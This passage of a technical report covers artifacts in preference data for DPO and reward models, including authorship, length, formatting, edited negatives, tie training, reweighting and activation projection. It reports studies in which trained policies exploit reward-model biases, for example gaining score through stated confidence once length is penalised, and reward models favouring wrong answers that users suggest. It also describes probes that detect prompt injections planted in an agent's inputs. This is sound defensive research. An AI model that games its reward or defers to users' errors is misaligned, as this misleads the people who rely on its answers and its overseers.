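| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The original data used answers from much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The best of the datasets made with weaker models matched it. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages only 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as Tülu before training, so imitating those responses can't explain Tülu's rise to 63.4. Style alone is also an unlikely explanation, because answers on MATH are either right or wrong.

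Always choosing the larger model's answer mislabeled some pairs, but GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. However, Huang and Goyal's fixed rule of choosing Gemma over Mistral, described earlier, made their policy worse. This may be because models from the same family share many habits, so a large and a small Qwen model differ more in quality and less in style than Gemma and Mistral do.

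Geng and colleagues also checked whether it mattered which answer was labeled as preferred. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2 instead. Both changes are small but in the expected directions.

A simpler experiment showed how strongly DPO can exaggerate a difference between chosen and rejected responses. Llama 3.2 3B wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per response before training. After training on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. Training moved the model in the direction of the difference, far beyond the chosen examples. This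 is useful when the difference is mathematical accuracy, but it can also happen with any habit that separates the two sources.

A quality gap between chosen and rejected answers didn't always help. Training Tülu on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32B or 14B version made it worse than before. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than Tülu's own. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger quality gaps generally gave better results up to a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off.

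The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the correct direction. Let a, b and c be these cosines for the student, the weaker teacher and the better teacher. Training on the difference between the teachers helps, under further conditions on the size of the problem and the training settings, if

(c − b)(1 − a²) − a × overlap > 0

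The overlap measures how much the irrelevant part of the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's errors. For example, a student with a cosine of 0.8 can learn from teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 if the overlap is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely overlap much. But if the better teacher has more of a flaw that the student shares, the overlap could be large enough to make the student worse.

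### Olmo 3 and later tests

Developers have since used this approach to train a full-scale model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, part of the preference data for the Instruct version matched chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the responses. In some of the longer conversations, the chosen final response came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from GPT-3.5.

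The Olmo team found that the larger models' answers were also longer, so it limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. The limit prevents extreme differences but doesn't fully remove the artifact. If every chosen response were 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, all the pairs would pass the filter and length would still predict every label. Because the dataset combines several kinds of pairs, we also can't tell from the finished model's performance how much the fixed source rule contributed.

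The gains may not carry over to every model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) lists five sets of benchmark changes for pairs in which a response from Qwen3 32B is chosen over one from Qwen3 0.6B. The average changes range from −0.14% to 0.67%, so this pairing had little effect in those tests. The experiments include OLMo2-1B-SFT, which has only 1 billion parameters, and results may differ for larger models.

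### Human text against the model's own answers

Self-Play Fine-Tuning, a method from 2024, deliberately makes authorship the difference between chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response is a human-written answer from a fine-tuning dataset, and the rejected response is the current model's answer to the same prompt. After each round of training, the updated model generates new rejected answers. The method needs no preference labels because it aims to make the model's answers indistinguishable from the human ones.

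The log ratio from earlier in the report, log(p/q), explains why this can work. At the lowest possible loss, DPO's reward matches it, which gives

new policy ∝ reference policy × (p / q)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is the constant in DPO's reward. Self-Play Fine-Tuning uses a loss of the same form, and the reference policy is the model that wrote the rejected answers, so it equals q. When β is 1, the two cancel and the new policy is p, the distribution of human answers.

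For example, suppose people give answer a 80% of the time and answer b 20% of the time, while the model gives a 20% of the time and b 80% of the time. The ratio p/q is 4 for a and 1/4 for b. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 80% for a and 20% for b, so the new policy matches the human answers. In the next round, the ratio is 1 for both answers, so the policy stays the same.

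With β = 0.5, the ratio is squared and the new policy gives answer a 98.5% of the time, well beyond the human rate. This resembles what happened with the bold headings. The formula also fits the results with Qwen pairs, where the ratio compares a larger Qwen model with a smaller one. Habits that both share cancel out, so only the differences between them change Tülu.

The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training reaches the minimum, and neither is true in practice. In Huang and Goyal's GSM8K experiment, described earlier, training on the same kind of pair made the policy less accurate.

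### Improving a generator and measuring a preference

A set of preference pairs can improve a policy and still produce a misleading probe. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chosen answers are all written by humans and are accurate 80% of the time, while the rejected answers are all written by a model and are accurate 60% of the time. As in the earlier two-feature example, a marker of machine style appears in 5% of the human answers and 95% of the model's, regardless of accuracy.

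If self-play makes the policy match the human answers, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The policy also loses most of its machine style, though that may not matter to anyone.

If a developer uses the same pairs to train a reward signal, the absence of the marker again has a weight of 5.89 in the best score, and accuracy has a weight of 0.98.

When the developer uses the score to choose among 16 drafts from the original model, there is a 56% chance that at least one draft lacks the marker. Such a draft always scores higher than those with the marker, whether or not it is accurate. Overall, the top-scoring draft is inaccurate about 17% of the time, compared with 40% for a random draft. If the score depended only on accuracy, the top-scoring draft would almost never be inaccurate, because at least one of the 16 is nearly always accurate.

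If drafts without the marker also tended to be less accurate, the score could do worse than random selection, as the probe trained on human and machine captions did. A policy trained to match the human answers would still reach 80% accuracy, because it would learn how often the features occur together in human text.

Higher benchmark scores for a policy are therefore weak evidence that the same pairs would train a good probe. The scores show that moving the policy from the rejected source towards the chosen one was useful. A probe that ranks several drafts by one model has to distinguish good from bad within a single source, and it can fit pairs whose labels depend only on the source without learning to do that.

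## Can a rejected response be made to differ in only one respect?

An edited negative is a copy of the chosen response with a deliberate, limited change. In the caption for the horse photograph mentioned earlier, "red fence" becomes "blue fence". The two captions have the same author, style and number of tokens, but the second is wrong about the photograph. A probe can learn almost nothing about length or authorship from such a pair.

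An edit often changes more than the intended fact. Thousands of edits that follow the same pattern can also create a new artifact, even if each one looks harmless.

### Editing captions by rule

Li and colleagues edit captions with simple text-processing rules instead of a language model, so one processor core can build 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. The table shows the mixture in their set of 15,000 pairs.

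| Negative | What the rule does | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single substitution | Changes one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 1.00 |
| Full substitution | Changes every such word it can find | 15% | 1.00 |
| Splice | Keeps the opening sentences and adds the end of another image's caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Shuffle | Reorders the sentences and drops about 30% of them | 10% | 0.69 |
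| Other image | Uses the caption of a different image | 8% | 1.10 |

Only the single substitutions, which make up half of the pairs, come close to changing one thing. Splices and shuffles also change the text's length and make it less coherent, and a model can detect these changes without the photograph.

The researchers also tested using only captions of other images as negatives, which aren't edits of the correct caption. They fine-tuned the whole 2-billion-parameter model on these instead of training a probe. The model learned to tell a photograph's own caption from another caption with 99% accuracy, but it scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 56.3% before fine-tuning. The drop is too small to show that training did harm, but the model evidently learned almost nothing that helped on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on edited captions gave 58.2%. The gap was wider in the length-sensitive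 safety and bias category, where the model scored 22.4% with other images' captions and 45.1% with edited ones.

Li and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why the two kinds of negative teach different things. Each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. Suppose 90% of captions are correct, whatever the topic. Negatives taken from other photographs' captions are then correct as often as the chosen captions, so the best score depends only on topic. If the negative is instead the same caption with its correctness reversed, the correct version is the chosen one in 90% of pairs, and the best score is higher for the correct version by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This works even if some of the original captions are wrong, as long as most are correct.

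Making the edits subtler affected benchmark scores less than one would expect if hard negatives made better training data. With one changed word per caption, a probe ordered 82.0% of held-out pairs correctly. With every editable word changed, an average of 13.6 per caption, a probe ordered 99.6% correctly. But the two probes' overall scores differed by less than a point on Multimodal RewardBench and on a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench. The single-word probe scored higher on VL-RewardBench's general questions, at 63.0% against 54.7%, but there are only 181 of them.

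### How edited captions compare with curated pairs

Li and colleagues also trained a probe on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the curated dataset mentioned earlier. It scored 54.4% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, which leave out safety and visual question answering. The probes trained on edited captions scored 57.4% to 58.4%, which is encouraging for data that needs no annotators. They also led by 2 to 5 points on VL-RewardBench, even though about a quarter of its pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. On the remaining pairs, a probe trained only on single-word substitutions led by 7.5 points.

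Each of these results comes from a single run. The edited captions are also longer than the RLAIF-V responses, so their probes processed more than twice as many tokens. The curated pairs contained useful information that the RLAIF-V probe couldn't extract, since the full fine-tuning on them described earlier gave better results on these categories than any of the probes.

Length also still affected the score after the edits, probably because training also compares captions of different photographs. It had opposite effects on the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models across eight random seeds. The shortened splices and shuffles can't easily explain this difference, since they should push both probes towards longer text. In theory, if training compared each caption only with its own copy, at exactly equal length, an ordinary penalty on large weights would give length no weight.

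The researchers applied the same idea to images. They changed a detail in a prompt, such as the colour of a motorcycle from black to purple, and generated images from the original and edited prompts with the same random seed. The same generator makes both images, so neither goes through an extra process that could leave traces in it. A probe trained on these pairs agreed with a benchmark's judgements on 56.0% of image pairs, compared with 52.7% for a probe trained on images from unrelated prompts. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.2%, so the better probe's gain was small, at 2.8 percentage points on 1,000 pairs.

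### Editing with a language model

A language model can introduce a faulty explanation or a wrong description of what someone is doing, which is hard to do with word lists. CausalNeg used a language model to break one requirement at a time in search documents. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit reference answers to questions about images. Their dataset, VaPR, contains 30,000 pairs in ten categories, including colour, counting and spatial relations.

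GPT-4o receives the question, the reference answer and instructions for the category. For counting, the instructions are to change only the numbers, choose realistic ones and keep the wording very similar. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image". "Five planes can be seen in the image" would be a poorer negative, because it changes the phrasing as well as the number.

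A language model may also use the same replacements too often. If GPT-4o turned most colours into orange, the word "orange" would become an artifact of the rejected responses. The researchers therefore keep a list of the most frequent replacements, update it after every ten edits and forbid GPT-4o to use anything on it. For yes-or-no questions, they balance the two answers and have GPT-4o paraphrase the chosen response as well as write the rejected one, which removes a difference in authorship. That difference remains in most other categories, because GPT-4o edits only the rejected response.

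Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with earlier datasets, including POVID, in which GPT-4V writes the rejected response, and RLAIF-V, which uses a model's own responses. Edit distance counts the words that have to change to turn one response into the other.

| Dataset | Average edit distance (words) | Average length difference (tokens) | Pairs with a longer rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
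| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 55% |

VaPR's pairs are much closer than the others, but its length differences are the most one-sided. The rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, usually by about one token, and the chosen response is longer in the other 21%, by about ten. Since the two shares add up to 100%, the 79% probably includes pairs of equal length, such as the one about planes. A model could still use these length differences, especially in answers of more than 100 tokens, where the average difference rises to 8 tokens. RLAIF-V's differences are larger but more evenly split, so they are more like noise than a shortcut.

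Training with DPO on VaPR improved results across ten benchmarks by a relative average of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The gains were uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, three of the ten benchmarks account for about three quarters of the total gain. Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the scores of all six models, so the gains came from the comparison with the edited responses rather than from further training on good answers.

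A comparison with POVID gives some evidence that the close matching mattered. When trained with DPO on POVID, the model quickly came to rank nearly all the training pairs correctly, as one would expect if length or style distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Its accuracy on VaPR rose gradually. LLaVA also scored higher after training on 10,000 VaPR pairs than on 17,000 POVID pairs, for example 74.4 against 67.2 on a test of open-ended answers. But the two datasets contain different questions, so style and length may not explain the whole difference.

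Training also seems to have biased the models towards answering "No". On NaturalBench, a benchmark that pairs similar images with opposite answers, the original models answered "Yes" too often. The trained models tended to answer "No" more often than "Yes", most clearly the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception, but better perception alone should move a model towards an equal split, so it doesn't seem to explain why the trained models favour "No".

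### Edits that a model can spot without the image

Some edits make a description improbable as well as wrong. In one VaPR example, a living room with white furniture becomes "predominantly turquoise", with turquoise furniture. A model could guess which description was false without seeing the photograph, because white living rooms are more common. The list of forbidden replacements may make this worse, since it blocks the colours that GPT-4o uses most and pushes it towards rarer ones.

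Tests for vision-language models have had the same problem. In these tests, a model has to prefer a correct caption to an altered one, and in some early versions the altered captions were recognisable from the text alone. SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, removed such captions, according to *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026). Each of its 7,511 items pairs an image with a correct caption and a fluent false one, which adds, replaces or swaps an object, an attribute or a relation. Beňová and colleagues tested six models, which chose correctly in 77% to 88% of cases. The models did best when the caption changed an object, and worse with attributes and relations.

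Li and colleagues tested more directly whether their probes had learned to detect edits instead of errors. They edited captions in ways that kept them true and checked whether the probes still scored the originals higher. The probe on the 2-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 51.2% of the time, close to chance, so it wasn't simply penalising edited text. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model did so only 29.1% of the time. Since both versions were true, something other than accuracy must have raised the edited version's score. That probe's tendency to score longer text higher could explain the result if the true edits added words.

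The language model assigned a higher log-likelihood to the original in 91% of these comparisons, so the edits left a detectable trace, though part of it may arise because a model from the same family had written the original captions. A probe trained on a different set of edits might well use that trace.

### Using genuine text in the wrong place

One way to avoid traces of editing is to use genuine text where it doesn't belong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, do this for reward models that score each step of a solution. Such models often mark plausible but wrong steps as correct, partly because their training data contain many more correct steps than incorrect ones. In PRM800K, a dataset of labelled solutions to mathematics problems, 73.1% of steps are correct.

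Agrawal and colleagues first pair correct and incorrect steps that follow the same partial solution. They then add negatives by temporal lookahead, which takes a later step from the same solution and marks it as a bad next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the negative could be the line that states the root, which may be correct but comes before the algebra that leads to it. They chose this method partly because artificial changes can leave superficial artifacts for the model to exploit.

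The chosen and rejected steps share an author, a problem and a notation, but they may still differ systematically. Suppose a solution has five steps, and each step serves as a negative at every earlier point. The last step is then rejected four times and chosen once, while the first is never rejected. A model could reduce its loss by giving low scores to anything that sounds like a conclusion. Some later steps may also be acceptable continuations, since a good solution can skip a line.

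| Training | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Qwen model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Labelled pairs, easiest first | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Lookahead data, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Labelled and lookahead pairs, easiest first | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The final version approves far fewer wrong steps but rejects about three times as many correct ones. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of step still rises from about 63% to 70%, so it isn't simply rejecting more steps of both kinds. Most of the benefit depends on comparing steps in pairs, because the lookahead data helped little when the model scored each step separately.

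Agrawal and colleagues then used the reward model to train a small Qwen policy with reinforcement learning. The policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the existing reward model, but it did slightly worse on two of the other five benchmarks. It is encouraging that the training carried over at all, because a step that comes too early is a different fault from a false step.

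Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, train models to compare two accounts of an event and copy out the clauses that agree, conflict or appear in only one account. The chosen response is the reference answer, and the rejected one is normally a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's attempt. They construct a rejected response only if that model gives no suitable answer, and the constructed response has the wrong content but a similar length and structure.

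A good answer quotes the two accounts, so the writer's style matters less here than in open-ended writing. A small model may still misquote or break the required format, which could reveal the source of the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers gave larger gains than preference training, and the main results don't show how much the constructed negatives contributed.

### Matching one shortcut at a time

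The clearest evidence that matched negatives change what a linear probe learns comes from security research. Developers can use probes to check whether an outsider has planted instructions in text that an AI agent has read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test of these probes without detecting planted instructions. It used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

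The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. Clean copies show the same point in the same conversation without the planted text, and look-alikes have the same formatting but harmless content. The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes wrongly flagged, across six models. All the probes used the same type of classifier.

| Harmless examples added | Clean copies flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
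|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Clean copies | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Clean copies mainly stopped the probes from relying on position, and look-alikes mainly stopped them from relying on formatting, but neither worked well against the other problem. Similarly, in preference data, a negative matched for length will probably do little about a habit such as using bullet points.

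These results come from applications included in the probes' training data. In new applications, the false alarm rate stayed low, but how well the probes detected real cases varied across models.

### Errors that nobody thought to insert

The choice of edits determines which errors a probe learns to recognise. Li and colleagues showed this by splitting their edited captions into two groups using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They trained one probe on edits that clearly lowered CLIP's score and another on edits that barely changed it, often because the edits came too late in the caption for CLIP to process.

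The two probes were almost equally accurate on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench, the probe trained on edits visible to CLIP was better at detecting invented details (78.4% against 72.0%), and the other was better on reasoning questions (63.4% against 56.8%). Even changing which colours and numbers the rules alter can therefore change the reward signal. A probe may give little weight to errors that the rules never introduce, such as a wrong guess about why someone is smiling.

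Edited negatives are harder than real mistakes on some datasets and easier on others, so their difficulty has to be measured. Beňová and colleagues compared handmade negatives with wrong answers that other models had retrieved for the same queries. On SVO-Probes, a benchmark whose negatives differ from the correct item in a subject, verb or object, models preferred the correct item to the handmade negative 85% of the time, but to the retrieved one only 77% of the time. On SugarCrepe, the handmade negatives were harder.

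For a probe that ranks a policy's responses, the relevant mistakes are the ones that policy makes. Li and colleagues took sets of 16 captions written by a policy and added copies with a single error. Every scorer they tested ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap between their scores was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores within the set, so ordinary differences between captions could easily outweigh an error.

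The probes had learned to compare a caption with a damaged copy of itself, but Best-of-N selection requires comparing captions that differ in many ways. In one test with captions from the 2-billion-parameter policy, 37.6% of the captions picked by the 8-billion-parameter model's probe mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph. The figure was 34.6% when the policy chose its most likely word at each step, and would have been 6.6% with a perfect selector. Li and colleagues then trained a probe on the policy's own errors instead.

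## Can training remove an artifact that remains in the data?

A developer may be unable to rebuild the pairs, perhaps because the dataset came from someone else or new annotations cost too much, but can still change the training or the finished model. CausalNeg, for example, adds a penalty when training search models. Three other recent methods add ties, reweight pairs or delete a direction from the activations.

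As the ocean example showed, collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, this is true whether the artifact itself predicts the winner or is only correlated with a feature that does.

### Adding ties that differ only in the artifact

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the artifact. A coin flip decides which response counts as chosen. Averaged over the two outcomes, the loss for a tie with score gap m is

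loss = −½ × [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

This is lowest when m is 0, so training on ties reduces the weight on whatever separates the two responses.

In the earlier two-feature example, lacking the marker of machine style had a weight of 5.89. Leaving quality aside, that weight is the log of 90.25/0.25, because the marker appears only in the rejected response in 90.25% of pairs and only in the chosen one in 0.25%. Adding one tie for every ten pairs adds 5 to both numbers, and the weight falls to log(95.25/5.25), or 2.90. With one tie for every pair, it falls to 1.03. The first few ties reduce the weight the most, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

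Some ties do more than others. If the model already scores the two responses equally, training on the tie changes nothing. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, *Selective Tie Learning* derives each tie's influence, the predicted reduction in the model's reliance on the artifact:

influence = (β / 2N) × tanh(m/2) × alignment

Here N is the number of ordinary pairs and β is DPO's constant. tanh(m/2) is 0 when the gap is 0 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The alignment term measures whether the tie's correction works against the model's current reliance after the other weights readjust. This term can make the influence negative, and the tie would then increase the reliance.

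Computing alignment in a large model takes a lot of computation. A rule that needs less is to train one model on the original pairs, score the ties with it and keep those with the largest gaps in either direction. The researchers prove that this rule is the best on average among those that use only the gaps, provided that the differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data.

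They tested both rules by training Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size, usually favoured the better hotel. To make a tie, they replaced these details with another hotel's. In a second task, the safer response was always chosen and usually contained more emoji. A tie in this task paired a safe response with a copy that had no emoji. The table shows percentage accuracy on new pairs, averaged over three seeds.

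| Ties added | Hotels, details misleading | Hotels, details uninformative | Responses, emoji uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| 500 at random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 77.5 |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1 | 92.9 | 81.3 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 84.0 |

The rule that needs less compute matched the influence calculation on the hotel data and beat it on the emoji data. Accuracy on new pairs with the original emoji pattern, where the shortcut still works, fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with all of them.

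The researchers trained each of these models from scratch. When they instead continued training the model that had already learned the shortcut, its accuracy improved but its reliance on the hotel details did not fall. The average squared score gap on held-out ties was 27.4 before the extra training and 32.8 after it, compared with 0.5 for the model trained from scratch. A developer who adds ties should therefore retrain the model from scratch rather than continue training the old one.

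Making a tie requires a way to change only the artifact. This is easy with emoji but hard with authorship, where a tie needs human and machine versions of the same answer that readers find equally good. A model could paraphrase the human answer, but someone would have to check that the paraphrase was no better or worse.

*Selective Tie Learning* also discusses an older method that doesn't require knowing what the artifact is. It takes two responses written for other prompts and treats them as a tie, since neither answers the current prompt. If a person wrote one and a model wrote the other, the tie should reduce the weight on authorship. But the two responses also differ in content, so the paper's theory doesn't cover such ties.

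### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs and labels but reduces the weight of any pair whose score gap depends heavily on presentation. Before training, simple rules produce up to six altered versions of each chosen response. The rules strip headings and bold type, cut repetition, tone down confident phrases and shorten responses that are much longer than the rejected one. A check on word overlap discards versions that have changed too much, and versions of mathematics and code responses must keep every number.

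During training, the current reward model compares each altered version with the unchanged rejected response. The pair's sensitivity s and its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss are

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of altered versions with m′ < 0

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where m is the original score gap, m′ is the gap after an alteration, and μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference.

For example, suppose μ is 0.5. If a pair has a gap of 2.0 and its altered versions have gaps of 1.9 and 1.6, s is 0.25 and the weight is 0.75. If another pair's gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1 with one alteration and to −0.2 with another, the average change is 0.45 and half of the versions reverse the preference, so s is 0.70 and the weight is 0.30. The formula doesn't account for the size of the original gap, so a pair whose gap drops from 5 to 4 gets the minimum weight even though the preference is far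 from reversing.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on human preference data. Accuracy improved most on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where surface features don't reliably indicate quality. It rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. Since guessing gives 50%, the smaller model stopped being misled by style but still couldn't identify the better response. On RewardBench 2 the gains were 2.6 and 0.1 points. Each figure seems to come from a single run.

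When the researchers recomputed the sensitivity scores throughout training, the smaller model scored 73.1% overall on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% after ordinary training. When they computed the scores only once, before training, it scored 66.4%. Those early scores can't identify which pairs will teach the model shortcuts, because it hasn't learned any yet. Recomputing the scores added about 12% overhead to training.

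Reweighting works only if some pairs depend on the artifact less than others. If authorship separates every pair equally well, every pair gets the same low weight, and multiplying the whole loss by 0.1 doesn't change which score minimises it. The rules alter only the chosen responses, so they would miss a stock phrase that a model put in the rejected ones, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

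### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct reward models that have already finished training. They collect texts with and without an artifact, average the final activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. For every new response, they then replace the activations h with

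h′ = h − α (p · h) p

When α is 1, this projection removes h's component along p. For a linear probe, projecting the activations has the same effect as removing the p component from the probe's weights, so the developer can correct the weights once.

Suppose a response has two activations, h = (4, 1), and the artifact changes only the first, so p = (1, 0). Then p · h = 4, and the projection turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). If readers' preferences depend only on the second activation, the projection has removed nothing useful.

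Now suppose readers' preferences follow the direction (0.6, 0.8), because something they like tends to come with the artifact. For instance, longer answers often contain more useful detail. The table compares two responses.

| Response | Activations | Value to readers | After projection | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 3.2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 3) | 2.4 | (0, 3) | 2.4 |

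Readers prefer A, but the corrected score is higher for B. The cosine between the artifact and preference directions is 0.6, so projecting out the artifact direction removes 0.6², or 36%, of the preference direction's squared length. With a cosine of 0.95, it would remove about 90%.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. They found a length direction by comparing concise and wordy correct answers to the same mathematics problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured concise answers and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Projecting out the length direction reduced both biases. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between the older model's rewards and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

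The same method reduced two other biases. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and projection reduced this penalty in all of them. All five also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and projection clearly reduced that bias in three. When the researchers removed the directions for all three biases together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They describe this as no worse than the original, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points.

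Another experiment shows that projection can harm real models when the artifact is correlated with useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each model's correct answer options and measured the correlation between the model's preference for high confidence and its ability to answer the question. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a Llama-based one. With α at 0.5, the correlation in the Llama-based model stayed at 0.35. That model's confidence direction evidently also carried information about whether it knew the answer.

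Projecting out a single direction didn't remove some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Projection couldn't reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

Reward models' bias toward particular language models' styles, the bias closest to authorship, also belongs in this group. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model's writing, compared with nine others. Rewards correlated with this measure at only about 0.1 on average, but for every reward model the correlation was 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models' styles. The researchers argue that this bias can't be removed using a single direction, because style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

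The difference between human and machine text may be easier to remove, since Quaremba and colleagues could largely separate the two with a linear boundary. But that doesn't show how much information about quality lies along the direction that separates them.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting for one bias can make a policy exploit another. Features such as length and expressed confidence correlate with each other and partly indicate quality. If a developer removes length from the reward, the policy can still raise its score by expressing more confidence.

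Suppose a reward gives weights of 1 to length, 1 to confidence and 0.5 to accuracy. A long, cautious and accurate draft scores 1.5, and a short, confident and wrong one scores 1. Removing the weight on length lowers the accurate draft's score to 0.5 and leaves the wrong one's at 1, so the wrong draft now ranks higher because the length bias no longer offsets the confidence bias.

A test on fixed data can miss this. In the standard version of such a correction, the developer estimates how strongly the reward r depends on a feature φ in some dataset and subtracts that part:

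r′ = r − g × φ

where g is the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit. In that dataset, the new reward has a coefficient of exactly zero on φ, and the other coefficients stay the same, so the correction appears to have worked. But a policy trained on r′ produces different texts, in which the features may be related differently.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the fixed dataset, even one that includes the true reward of every text, can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting policies for which all such measurements are identical. After training on the corrected reward, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, and two get worse, one because of another bias and the other because the correction removed something useful.

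In a practical test, they trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
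| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Multiple-choice accuracy and agreement with users' mistakes did not change significantly. But the experiment doesn't show that the pursuit of confidence caused the 15-point loss in accuracy, because confidence rose by only 0.04 and pressure to be brief could have harmed the answers in other ways.

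The argument applies most directly to projection, which subtracts one feature from a finished reward. When Lamparth and colleagues retested projection with Best-of-N selection, it improved the results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. An older method, which estimates the overall effect of length and subtracts it, did less well. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones Best-of-N compares, three of the four newer models developed a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent test of projection.

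The paper's definition of a single-feature correction includes ties aimed at one artifact, but the paper doesn't test such ties. In the hotel experiment, the designers knew every relevant feature, and accuracy rose even when the irrelevant details were uninformative, so a harmful substitution of one feature for another is unlikely there. With ordinary text, a policy could switch to a feature that the ties don't vary.

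DynaCF fits the definition less closely because it reduces reliance on several surface features at once. But all the evidence for it comes from RM-Bench and the two versions of RewardBench, and Lamparth and colleagues' proof covers such benchmarks. Gains on them don't show how a policy trained with the reward model would behave.

### When source and label always coincide

Suppose people wrote every chosen response and a model wrote every rejected one. Readers might care only about accuracy, and the human answers happen to be more accurate, or they might like human writing itself. The developer's rule produces the same pairs in both cases, so a method that uses only those pairs must produce the same probe. The developer can measure how well source predicts the label, but can't tell from these pairs whether readers care about the source.

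If the developer estimates the authorship direction p from these same pairs, p points along the average difference between chosen and rejected activations. Projecting out p reduces that average difference to zero, which removes any average difference in quality together with authorship. A linear probe then has its lowest Bradley-Terry loss when its weights are all zero, so it learns nothing.

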